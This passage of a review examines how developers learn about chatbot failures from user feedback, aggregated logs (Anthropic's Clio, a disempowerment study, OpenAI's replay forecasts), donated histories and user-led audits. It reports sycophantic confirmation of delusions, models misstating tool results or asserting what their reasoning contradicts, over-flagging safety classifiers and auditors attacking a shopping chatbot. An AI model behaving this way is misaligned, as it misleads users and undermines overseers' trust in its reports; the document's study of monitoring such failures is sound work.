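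However, the researchers simulated the copying, using datasets with known preferences and choosing how likely users were to act. Their proof that the method is unbiased also requires the estimated probabilities to be correct, which a developer would struggle to check with copying data alone. For example, 4% of users would copy an answer if it satisfied 80% of them and 5% of those satisfied users copied it, or if it satisfied only 8% and half of those copied it.

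Written feedback has the same problems, except that most visible reactions are negative. A programmer usually finds out within seconds that code doesn't run and has a reason to say so, but someone who reads a wrong date in a history answer may never find out. A developer who compares only the number of corrections could conclude that the chatbot is worse at programming than at history when the opposite is true.

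### How much can a model learn from it?

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described this feedback as a large and useful source of training data. In 2025, Liu and colleagues agreed that it was informative about users but found it unreliable for training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, got better results by focusing on dissatisfied users. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that earlier tests had underestimated the value of feedback because language models judge the improvements poorly. In November 2026, Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* reported on a small model that kept training on users' reactions for weeks.

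| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | 8,448 examples of positive feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M | Three models before and after training on them | A human rater preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons | Real |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 conversations with negative feedback from each public dataset | New answers written with the feedback or from scratch | On LMSYS-Chat-1M, answers written with feedback won 19% of comparisons | Real |
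| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (DRIFT) | More than 10,000 WildChat conversations with dissatisfied users | DRIFT against the original model and two other training methods | The smaller model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 | Real, with labels from GPT-4 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2026 | 2,000 answers with planted errors and 1,000 real cases | Revisions written with and without feedback | In the real cases, a larger model resolved 89% with feedback and 70% without | Simulated for planted errors, otherwise real |
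| Kongsilp, 2026 | 127 training runs lasting up to a year | Different ways of choosing what to learn from | The best reader of reactions worked well for two weeks, then performance declined | All simulated |

The 2024 result is encouraging, but the starting models had been trained only to predict text, so training them on almost any set of decent chatbot answers might have made them better at conversation.

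Liu and colleagues tested whether a user's complaint helps a stronger model write a better answer. The model received a request that had led to a complaint, and either answered it from scratch or revised the old answer using the complaint. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model preferred the revised answers only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the reward model could also see the complaint, which is still no advantage over answering from scratch. Training a model on the content of the feedback improved its performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

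In their September 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a strong language model as the judge on cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge, which could also declare a tie, chose the corrected version in 34% of the real cases from the larger model and 54% of those from the smaller one. The researchers argue that improvements in style skewed the judge's choices. This could explain part of the earlier negative result.

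Their evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real feedback. With a planted error, the researchers knew what had to change. In the real cases, they counted a problem as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked, which favors a model that has seen the user's request. Human reviewers also agreed with the automatic verdicts much less in the real cases, where Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

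The paper's title is also too strong, since the larger model resolved 70% of the real cases without any feedback. The researchers tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model. Still, even a complaint as vague as the tenant's "That's no good" can help. Telling the smaller model only that its answer contained a problem raised the share of planted errors it fixed from 49.2% to 59.5%.

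DRIFT trains on complaints. It treats the answer that displeased the user as an example to avoid, then shows the current model the complaint and asks for a better answer. Training makes the model more likely to give the new answer and less likely to give the old one, and the process repeats with the updated model. In the data, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and only 5% contained satisfaction, so complaints provide more material. A rival method that used answers with positive reactions lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds, although it also differed from DRIFT in other ways. Language models grade the benchmarks in this study, so some of DRIFT's gain could come from stylistic changes that such judges favour.

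Kongsilp's experiments show that a few misread reactions can do lasting damage. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked on 30 tasks a day and were trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, one judge counted polite messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me" as signs of success. In three of the five runs with this judge, the models stopped completing purchases after the first night because they had been trained on one to three failed attempts that it had accepted.

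An earlier version of the judge, trained partly on almost 40,000 of WildReward's labels, made the same kind of mistake when users gave thanks for a failed attempt. This suggests that the labels covered too few polite expressions of disappointment.

A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five runs that used this judge scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 that models reached when they learned from the true outcomes. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp could not explain the decline. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but some earlier runs with even fewer accepted attempts had kept their gains for two weeks.

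These numbers are weak evidence of how quickly a large commercial model would decline. The models tested were tiny, Kongsilp scripted the behaviour of the shop's users, and the models mostly learned how to finish a purchase. But a developer who plans automatic updates should still take the misread thanks seriously. There is better evidence for using feedback to repair the current answer than for letting it change a model without supervision.

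### Errors that the user notices and errors that they don't

In-conversation feedback is useful for exposing misunderstandings, ignored instructions and missing details, because users know what they asked for and can compare it with the answer. It also reveals errors that appear as soon as someone tries to use the result, such as code that won't run. A user's correction can also give the developer part of the right answer.

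User feedback can also help with excessive refusals, if the developer separates them from justified ones. Peng and colleagues' check also identifies refusals of harmless requests. Refusals did not cause most complaints in the public datasets, though. Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before praise as before criticism.

Feedback is much less reliable when a bad answer gives users what they want. Someone who has persuaded a chatbot to help with something harmful has no reason to complain, and a flattered user may thank it. The evidence can also omit long conversations, in which safeguards can weaken. Peng and colleagues excluded conversations with more than 20 turns of history.

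The most serious gap in this feedback is errors that users never notice. Kongsilp tested this with a customer-service benchmark in which simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for a change it had made wrongly or not at all. The judge that selected conversations for training interpreted the thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so misplaced thanks can't account for the whole decline.

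A better classifier would not solve this, because the customers did not know that anything had gone wrong. Kongsilp suggests also looking at later events, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. That can work when the same company runs the chatbot and records the outcome. But if the tenant's landlord actually has more than 24 hours to repair the heating, she may learn this from him days later, while the developer will see only a conversation that ended with thanks and a final question. The developer would catch the error only if someone who knows the law checked the answer or the tenant came back and said what happened.

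## Studying usage logs in aggregate

Usage logs include conversations that drew no rating, complaint or report, so a developer can search them for problems that nobody mentioned. But staff can't read millions of messages a day, and many of those messages contain private or distressing material. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to address both problems. It uses language models to summarise and group conversations, so that staff can read descriptions of the groups without opening the transcripts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

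### How Clio groups conversations

Suppose several thousand people ask Claude about repairs that their landlords haven't made.

1. Clio extracts attributes from each conversation. It calculates some directly, such as the number of turns, and has a language model write others, such as a short description of the topic. The model's instructions tell it to leave out private information, such as a tenant's name.
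2. Clio turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then groups descriptions with similar numbers, so "radiator broken since Monday" and "no heating for a week" could end up together.
3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model also checks the remaining summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
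5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst might start at "housing advice", open "disputes with landlords" and then find the group about repairs. A map of the groups can also show, for example, where Claude refuses most often.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system in several ways:

| Test | Data | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
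| Rebuilding known topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations in several languages | 94% ended up in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing | Whether Clio recovers topics that the researchers already knew were there |
| Privacy audit | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | No group with private information in the final output | Whether private details reach the analyst |
| Comparison with safety classifiers | A random sample of Claude.ai conversations | A correlation of 0.71 across groups | Whether a model's "concern score" agrees with Anthropic's existing classifiers about which groups are worrying |

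These results are good evidence that the method can describe what people use Claude for. They are weaker evidence that it can find unknown failures, because no test checked whether an analyst would notice a new kind of failure planted in the data.

A failure can also be spread over many groups. A chatbot that invents sources will do so in some conversations about history, some about medicine and some about law. If Clio groups these conversations by task, no group will look unusual. The analyst could group conversations by the chatbot's mistakes instead, but then the model that writes the descriptions has to recognise the mistakes.

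Minimum group sizes make rare failures even harder to find. In a sample of a million conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 should appear about ten times. A minimum of 20 accounts per group would make Clio discard these conversations even if it had grouped them all together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

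### Searching for misuse and unexpected behaviour

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Clio can then find smaller groups, but it protects privacy much less.

Some abuse is visible only across conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and banned them after concluding that someone was coordinating them.

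In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had tested the model beforehand but expected to have missed some risks, so after the launch it also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude controlled a computer. Staff used the results to improve safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues' account of the launch gives no example of an unexpected behaviour that Clio found, so it is hard to judge how well the search worked.

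There is better evidence that Clio can find mistakes in Anthropic's own safety systems. The researchers looked for groups of conversations that the safety classifiers often flagged but a model had scored as harmless. These included requests for help with CVs, programmers' security questions, and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in *Dungeons & Dragons*. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. People may not know that their CV was wrongly flagged, so Anthropic could hardly have relied on users to report it. However, the researchers identified these errors by treating the model's score as correct.

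### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic researchers later adapted Clio to look for a harm they had defined in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations. The researchers grouped the concerning ones only after this rating, to see what they had in common.

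In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does later, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. Opus rated the potential for each of the three types as none, mild, moderate or severe.

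| Type of potential | What it means | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user does this systematically ("I only trust your ethical guidance") |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

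Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rate may well differ for other chatbots, since they have different users and behave differently.

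The risk depended heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential of at least one type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about healthcare or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A developer who looked only at the overall average could miss how common the problem is in conversations about relationships.

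In some conversations, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting the user. In others, users asked Claude what to say in nearly every message to a romantic interest and sent its words with little or no change.

The study also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, which it calls actualised disempowerment. It found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

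Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice is counted only if they return to the same conversation and mention it. They found no actualised value judgement distortion in the random sample, but they don't take this as evidence that it never happened. The man who ate bromide would probably not have appeared in these figures unless he had returned to tell the chatbot he was ill.

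#### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend on the judgement of a model, Opus. To check it, one person labelled 350 ratings, and Opus was within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

A check of this size also can't rule out small error rates that would matter a lot here. If the whole process wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, such mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. Other errors lower the rates, since the first screening step lost just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Opus, an Anthropic model, judged conversations with Anthropic models, so it may have overlooked faults it shares with them. The researchers advise against treating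 the rates as precise.

#### Users often liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the harm had visibly occurred. Conversations with actualised action or value judgement distortion had a much lower share of thumbs up than average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. Conversations with actualised reality distortion were still rated above average, perhaps because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to mark the chatbot down for agreeing.

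This fits what happened with GPT-4o, but it doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users in this analysis rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The sample also includes only people who chose to rate.

In the same sample, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

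Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training on 360 artificial prompts written to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, whereas users' ratings had clearly favored them.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Clio and the disempowerment study describe models that people are already using. Williams and colleagues forecast how new OpenAI models would behave by replaying old conversations through them. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 conversations after release. GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets of replies.

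Some of the forecasts were very good and others were worse than assuming nothing would change. The rates below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
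| Presenting facts as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay is most useful for warning of coming changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in seven.

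Replay is less impressive as an estimate of the rate itself. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the actual rate than assuming GPT-5.2's rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average by the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of them.

Williams and colleagues also did not make these forecasts entirely before the release. They registered a first set in advance, improved the method after GPT-5.4 was out, and froze the new forecasts before looking at the results.

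The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the calculator forecast was off by a factor of 21. Tools are particularly difficult because an unreleased model that can edit files or send messages could do real damage during the test, so a second model has to imitate the tools' responses.

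Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model aids such as the original session and a copy of the code. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the aids, the rate fell to 11.6%.

Replay normally covers a single new reply. The user's earlier messages are reactions to the old model, so replay doesn't show how the user would react to the new one. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem grew as the user built on the chatbot's agreement. A new model that starts this pattern might seem only slightly too agreeable in its first reply.

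### Logs that outsiders can study

Outsiders can't check most of these results. OpenAI acknowledges that the best evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could repeat the study on its own chatbot, but an independent researcher can't repeat it on the same 1.5 million conversations.

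Public collections of conversations help a little. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) mainly analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers can't release those logs, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat for others to check. They had to leave out WildChat data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of a large surge in activity that didn't look like conversation. WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so it is unreliable for tracking how one person's use changes over time.

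Users can also donate their own logs without the developer's help. ChatGPT lets people export their history, and in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to the personal data companies hold about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories and answered a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, so donated logs may be much better for studying problems that develop slowly.

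A larger project recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used this panel to describe general ChatGPT use, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses it to study the safety of health conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in the same four countries.

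Donated histories let researchers follow one person over months and see whether a belief or habit returns, which the disempowerment study couldn't do because it looked at each conversation in isolation. Researchers can also ask donors what happened next. Because the projects don't select people who were harmed, as some collections of logs do, researchers can estimate how often a problem occurs among the donors.

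But the donors aren't typical users. They do paid online tasks and agreed to share their chat history for money, and people with the most private conversations may be the least willing to take part. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* describes its sample as a convenience sample, with no attempt to balance age, gender or education. There are also too few donated conversations to estimate how often rare failures occur. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about twice in the collection of 202,590, which is only enough to show that it exists.

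### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and trouble at work, usually because they want help. They may have accepted a privacy policy without expecting a company to analyse those conversations. One objection to this analysis is that a stranger might learn something about an identifiable person. Another is that the company should not be studying the conversations at all.

Aggregation protects users' privacy fairly well. An analyst who sees only that many tenants ask about broken heating learns nothing about any one of them. Clio's definition of private information also includes details that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

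However, this protection has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, but found it difficult to apply to written summaries. They instead rely on several imperfect safeguards, which they acknowledge could fail together. A summary can also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

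Removing names protects people less when researchers keep whole conversations. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a job and a home town may be easy to identify without a name. The projects with donated logs remove personal details automatically, yet *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) both study the privacy risks that remain in such data. Donors at least choose to take part and know that researchers will study their history.

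Aggregation does little to address consent. OpenAI's replay study handled consent separately, by excluding users who had not let the company use their data. Aggregation also doesn't stop a company from using the same system to monitor individuals. Anthropic's safety version of Clio does this to find abusive accounts. The civil liberties and privacy experts Anthropic consulted raised the question of government access to the data.

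Rating an answer can also reduce a user's privacy, though the user may think they are sharing only an opinion about the answer. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, which is why Sharma and colleagues could study a whole year of them. The person who checked the model's judgements also used rated conversations.

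## Public posts and investigations led by users

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, but anyone can post a screenshot of what a system did and ask whether others get the same result. User-driven audits often start this way. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) described the practice and collected 15 examples, involving search engines, translation software, a credit card and other products. All predate ChatGPT, but the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 followed a similar course.

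### How users investigate a fault together

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had trouble recognising a colleague with darker skin. Twitter automatically cropped the preview so that it showed only the user, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that the two people swapped sides and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

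Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell, who is white, and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the result, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them that the cropping software didn't use facial recognition. The press reported the story, and Twitter, which had said it tested the software for bias before using it, promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

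Shen and colleagues divide a user-led audit into four phases. Someone notices a problem, others hear about it, users propose and test explanations, and ideally someone provides a remedy, though many audits stop before this last phase.

Swapping the ties was a good experiment because it changed only one thing. Some faults can be shown with less work. When Google Photos labelled a photo of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough, since that label is never acceptable for people. A single cropped picture is weak evidence of racial bias, because the software always has to leave something out. Users need many comparisons to show that it favours one group, and they may not post the ones that show no bias.

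Shen and colleagues examined four cases closely:

| Case | What users noticed | How they worked | Publicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter and race, 2020 | Previews left out people with darker skin | Together, building on each other's tests | A lot | Twitter promised changes |
| Twitter and gender, 2019 | A preview cut off the heads of two women but not of two men | Mostly alone, with few tests | Little | No change |
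| Yelp, from 2011 | Good reviews seemed to disappear after business owners refused to buy advertising | Together, on Yelp's own forum | A lot | Almost 700 lawsuits, none successful |
| Booking.com | The lowest possible marks for a hotel produced a score of 2.5 out of 10 | Alone, inside their hotel reviews | Little | The company later lowered the minimum to 1 |

Yelp's critics got far more attention than Booking.com's, although only the Booking.com critics had proof. Anyone could enter the lowest marks on Booking.com and see the resulting score. Yelp's users couldn't see how its filter worked, and the missing reviews had other possible explanations, such as reviewers having few friends on the site or writing very little. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case spread because people's livelihoods were at stake and because they could talk to each other on the forum.

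These cases don't show how often user-driven audits succeed. The researchers started with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so they would have missed most faults that one person posted about and everyone else ignored.

Chatbots are also harder to investigate than cropping software. Two people who type the same question can get different answers, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations can change how it responds to each person. A user who fails to reproduce a strange answer can't easily tell whether the cause was chance, a change to the model, or the first user's history.

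### Tools that help users investigate

A single complaint about an AI system may describe a random error. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) built Deblinder, a tool for finding patterns in large numbers of complaints. Programmers can often fix ordinary software after one bug report, partly because the software records where the code failed. An AI model leaves no such record, so developers need many descriptions of the same failure and must then check that the pattern is real.

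The researchers tested Deblinder on a model that recognises whether someone in a photo is wearing glasses. The model was more than 99% accurate overall, but a model that accurate can still fail for everyone in a group that makes up 0.5% of the photos. Crowd workers wrote short explanations of why they thought the model had got a photo wrong, and Deblinder placed explanations with similar meanings close together on a map. A developer who suspected a pattern could then search for similar photos or edit one to see whether the model's answer changed.

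Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder and found consistent failures, with evidence for them. Retraining the model on more photos of the kinds they identified improved its performance. However, the method works only if users can understand the input and see the output. Users can tell whether a photo shows glasses, but they may not know when the answer to a medical question is wrong.

Users are useful partly because they know where to look for failures. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system called mosques and synagogues "churches". In 2022, DeVos and colleagues ran behavioural studies of how users, alone and in groups, find faults that experts miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*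 (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites that work in arguing that expert audits can fail when the auditors lack the relevant cultural knowledge and experience.

Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried involving users in audits. The practitioners wanted to understand how users experience harmful behaviour and to find problems their teams had overlooked. Some also needed evidence to persuade colleagues that work on fairness mattered. But they struggled to recruit people with relevant experience, and to guide them without passing on the team's blind spots. Their companies also worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk, and the profit motive could work against protecting small groups.

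Disagreement between users was another difficulty, because a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. Suppose 100 people judge an answer that insults a group to which five of them belong. If those five and five others object, the answer still passes by 90 votes to 10.

IndieLabel (Lam and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that lets each person audit a system by their own standards. As Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a user labels a few of a model's outputs, and the tool predicts how that user would label the rest, based on the labels of people with similar views. The user can then flag possible biases and write a report for the people responsible for the system. This keeps minority opinions visible, although most of the labels are predicted rather than given by the user.

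*WeAudit* (2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators that lets users see each other's tests. They try prompts, inspect the images and consider what might be wrong, then write reports that others discuss and verify. The tool gives people a place to do what Twitter users had to organise in scattered threads. In a several-week field study, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and practitioners considered the reports clear enough to act on.

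Park and colleagues added AI assistants to a similar process and tested it with 71 people, who tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave. One assistant suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% without this help to 14.2% with it, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

But the assistants' help also influenced the auditors' judgement. Suggestions could narrow what the auditors tried next, and the auditors often accepted the assistants' assessments and drafts with few changes. If many users submit a language model's opinion under their own names, the developer may mistake it for independent agreement. The four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the auditors had covered, whether the attacks would still work after a fix, and how well the assistants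 performed.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People also post about AI products without trying to investigate anything. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the data. However, Reddit's users tend to be younger, more educated and more often white and male than the general population.

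The researchers did not choose the topics in advance.

1. They turned each post into an embedding and trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to describe each post using a few features from a fixed set. They allowed 128 features in total and four per post, and gave more weight to posts with more votes and comments.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, named the features. The researchers removed 42 that were too general, too rare, or about images or product releases, which left 86.
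3. The same model labelled every post three times for each remaining feature, and the majority label counted.
4. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of posts per day and averaged it over 30 days.
5. They fitted a line to each trend that could change slope only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases.

The fitted line is

λ(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

where *t* is the day, β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of release *j*, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. To check that a bend didn't depend on a few posts, the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples and kept only bends that appeared in at least half of them.

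| Topic | Share of posts in January 2023 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% (November 2025) |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% (November 2025) |

Posts about therapy and posts about companionship both began rising faster when GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. Mostly different people wrote the two kinds of post, and only 364 posts were about both. People writing about therapy were more likely to describe a benefit or worry about privacy. Those writing about companionship more often gave the chatbot a name or complained that it had recently got worse.

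The date is approximate because the line could bend only at the chosen releases, and 13 May was the only option between 10 January and 30 July 2024. OpenAI rolled out memory in April 2024, and if that had started the rise, the method would probably still have placed the bend in May. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise.

One in five posts that discussed therapy but not companionship told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts, so more posts about therapy don't necessarily mean more harm. Some of these people may have been right that it helped, but others may have been describing a dependence they didn't recognise as a problem.

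### Could monitoring have raised an alert in October 2024?

Dai and colleagues also built PuLSE, a monitor that processes posts in the order they appeared, and ran it on the same data. It learned its first set of topics from posts up to March 2023. Three times, its topics stopped describing new posts well, and it learned a new set from everything posted up to that point. An analyst can choose topics to watch and get an alert if one becomes more common.

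The alert works like a bet with imaginary money. The monitor starts with 1 unit and bets each day that the share of posts on a topic will be more than 5% above its earlier average, so more than 2.1% if the average was 2%. After each day it multiplies the money by

1 + λ(*x* − μ₀)

where *x* is the day's share, μ₀ is the level it must exceed, and λ, here a number from 0 to 1, is the size of the bet. If the topic's expected share stays at or below μ₀, there is at most a 10% chance that the money will ever grow to 10 units, no matter how long the monitor runs. PuLSE sends an alert when it passes 10.

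Watching more topics creates more chances for a false alert, so the monitor raises its alert threshold to 30 units for three topics and 640 for 64, which delays the alert. The table compares a therapy topic learned in April 2024 with the closest topic learned in September 2023, which covered medical and psychological advice.

| Number of topics watched | Alert for the April 2024 topic | Alert for the September 2023 topic |
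|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 October 2024 | 19 December 2024 |
| 3 | 29 October 2024 | 19 February 2025 |
| 10 | 14 November 2024 | 21 April 2025 |
| 64 | 17 December 2024 | 30 May 2025 |

The therapy topic from March 2023 would never have triggered an alert. An analyst who relied on the September 2023 topic and watched all 64 topics would have learned of the rise a month after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

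The researchers took several steps to avoid hindsight. The monitor learned each set of topics only from earlier posts, and a fixed rule determined when to learn a new set. Under that rule, the April 2024 topics were in use that October. Each test used only posts that appeared after the analyst had chosen the topic, and its error rate accounted for daily checks. Starting the test in April or May 2024 made almost no difference to the date of the alert.

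These steps guard against statistical errors, but not against hindsight in choosing topics. Dai and colleagues picked the therapy topics by hand, already knowing that emotional reliance on chatbots had become a public concern. They report alert dates for five topics, including spirituality and gratitude towards ChatGPT, all of which eventually raised alerts. Without results for the other topics, readers can't tell whether the therapy alert would have stood out or been one of dozens that week. The researchers acknowledge that perhaps nobody would have considered gratitude important at the time.

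The study also used some tools and data that weren't available in October 2024. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.1 until April 2025, so an analyst at the time would have needed another model to name the topics. The researchers updated the vote and comment counts in January 2026, but a live monitor would have had to use the counts available on the day.

The concern predated October 2024. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance that August in its system card for GPT-4o, a document about the model's risks, and by late 2024 some news outlets were describing therapy as a growing use of chatbots. The alert would have added evidence that the subject was becoming more common among people who post. That evidence could have justified reading the posts or searching ChatGPT's logs, but it would have been a weak reason to change the model.

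The study is good evidence that the information was available, which is all that Dai and colleagues claim, but much less convincing evidence that someone would have noticed it. They now run a public site that updates the analysis daily, so they could test this more fairly by publishing the list of topics they are watching, recording every alert, and counting how many turn out to matter.

### Why OpenAI's 1.9% can also be right

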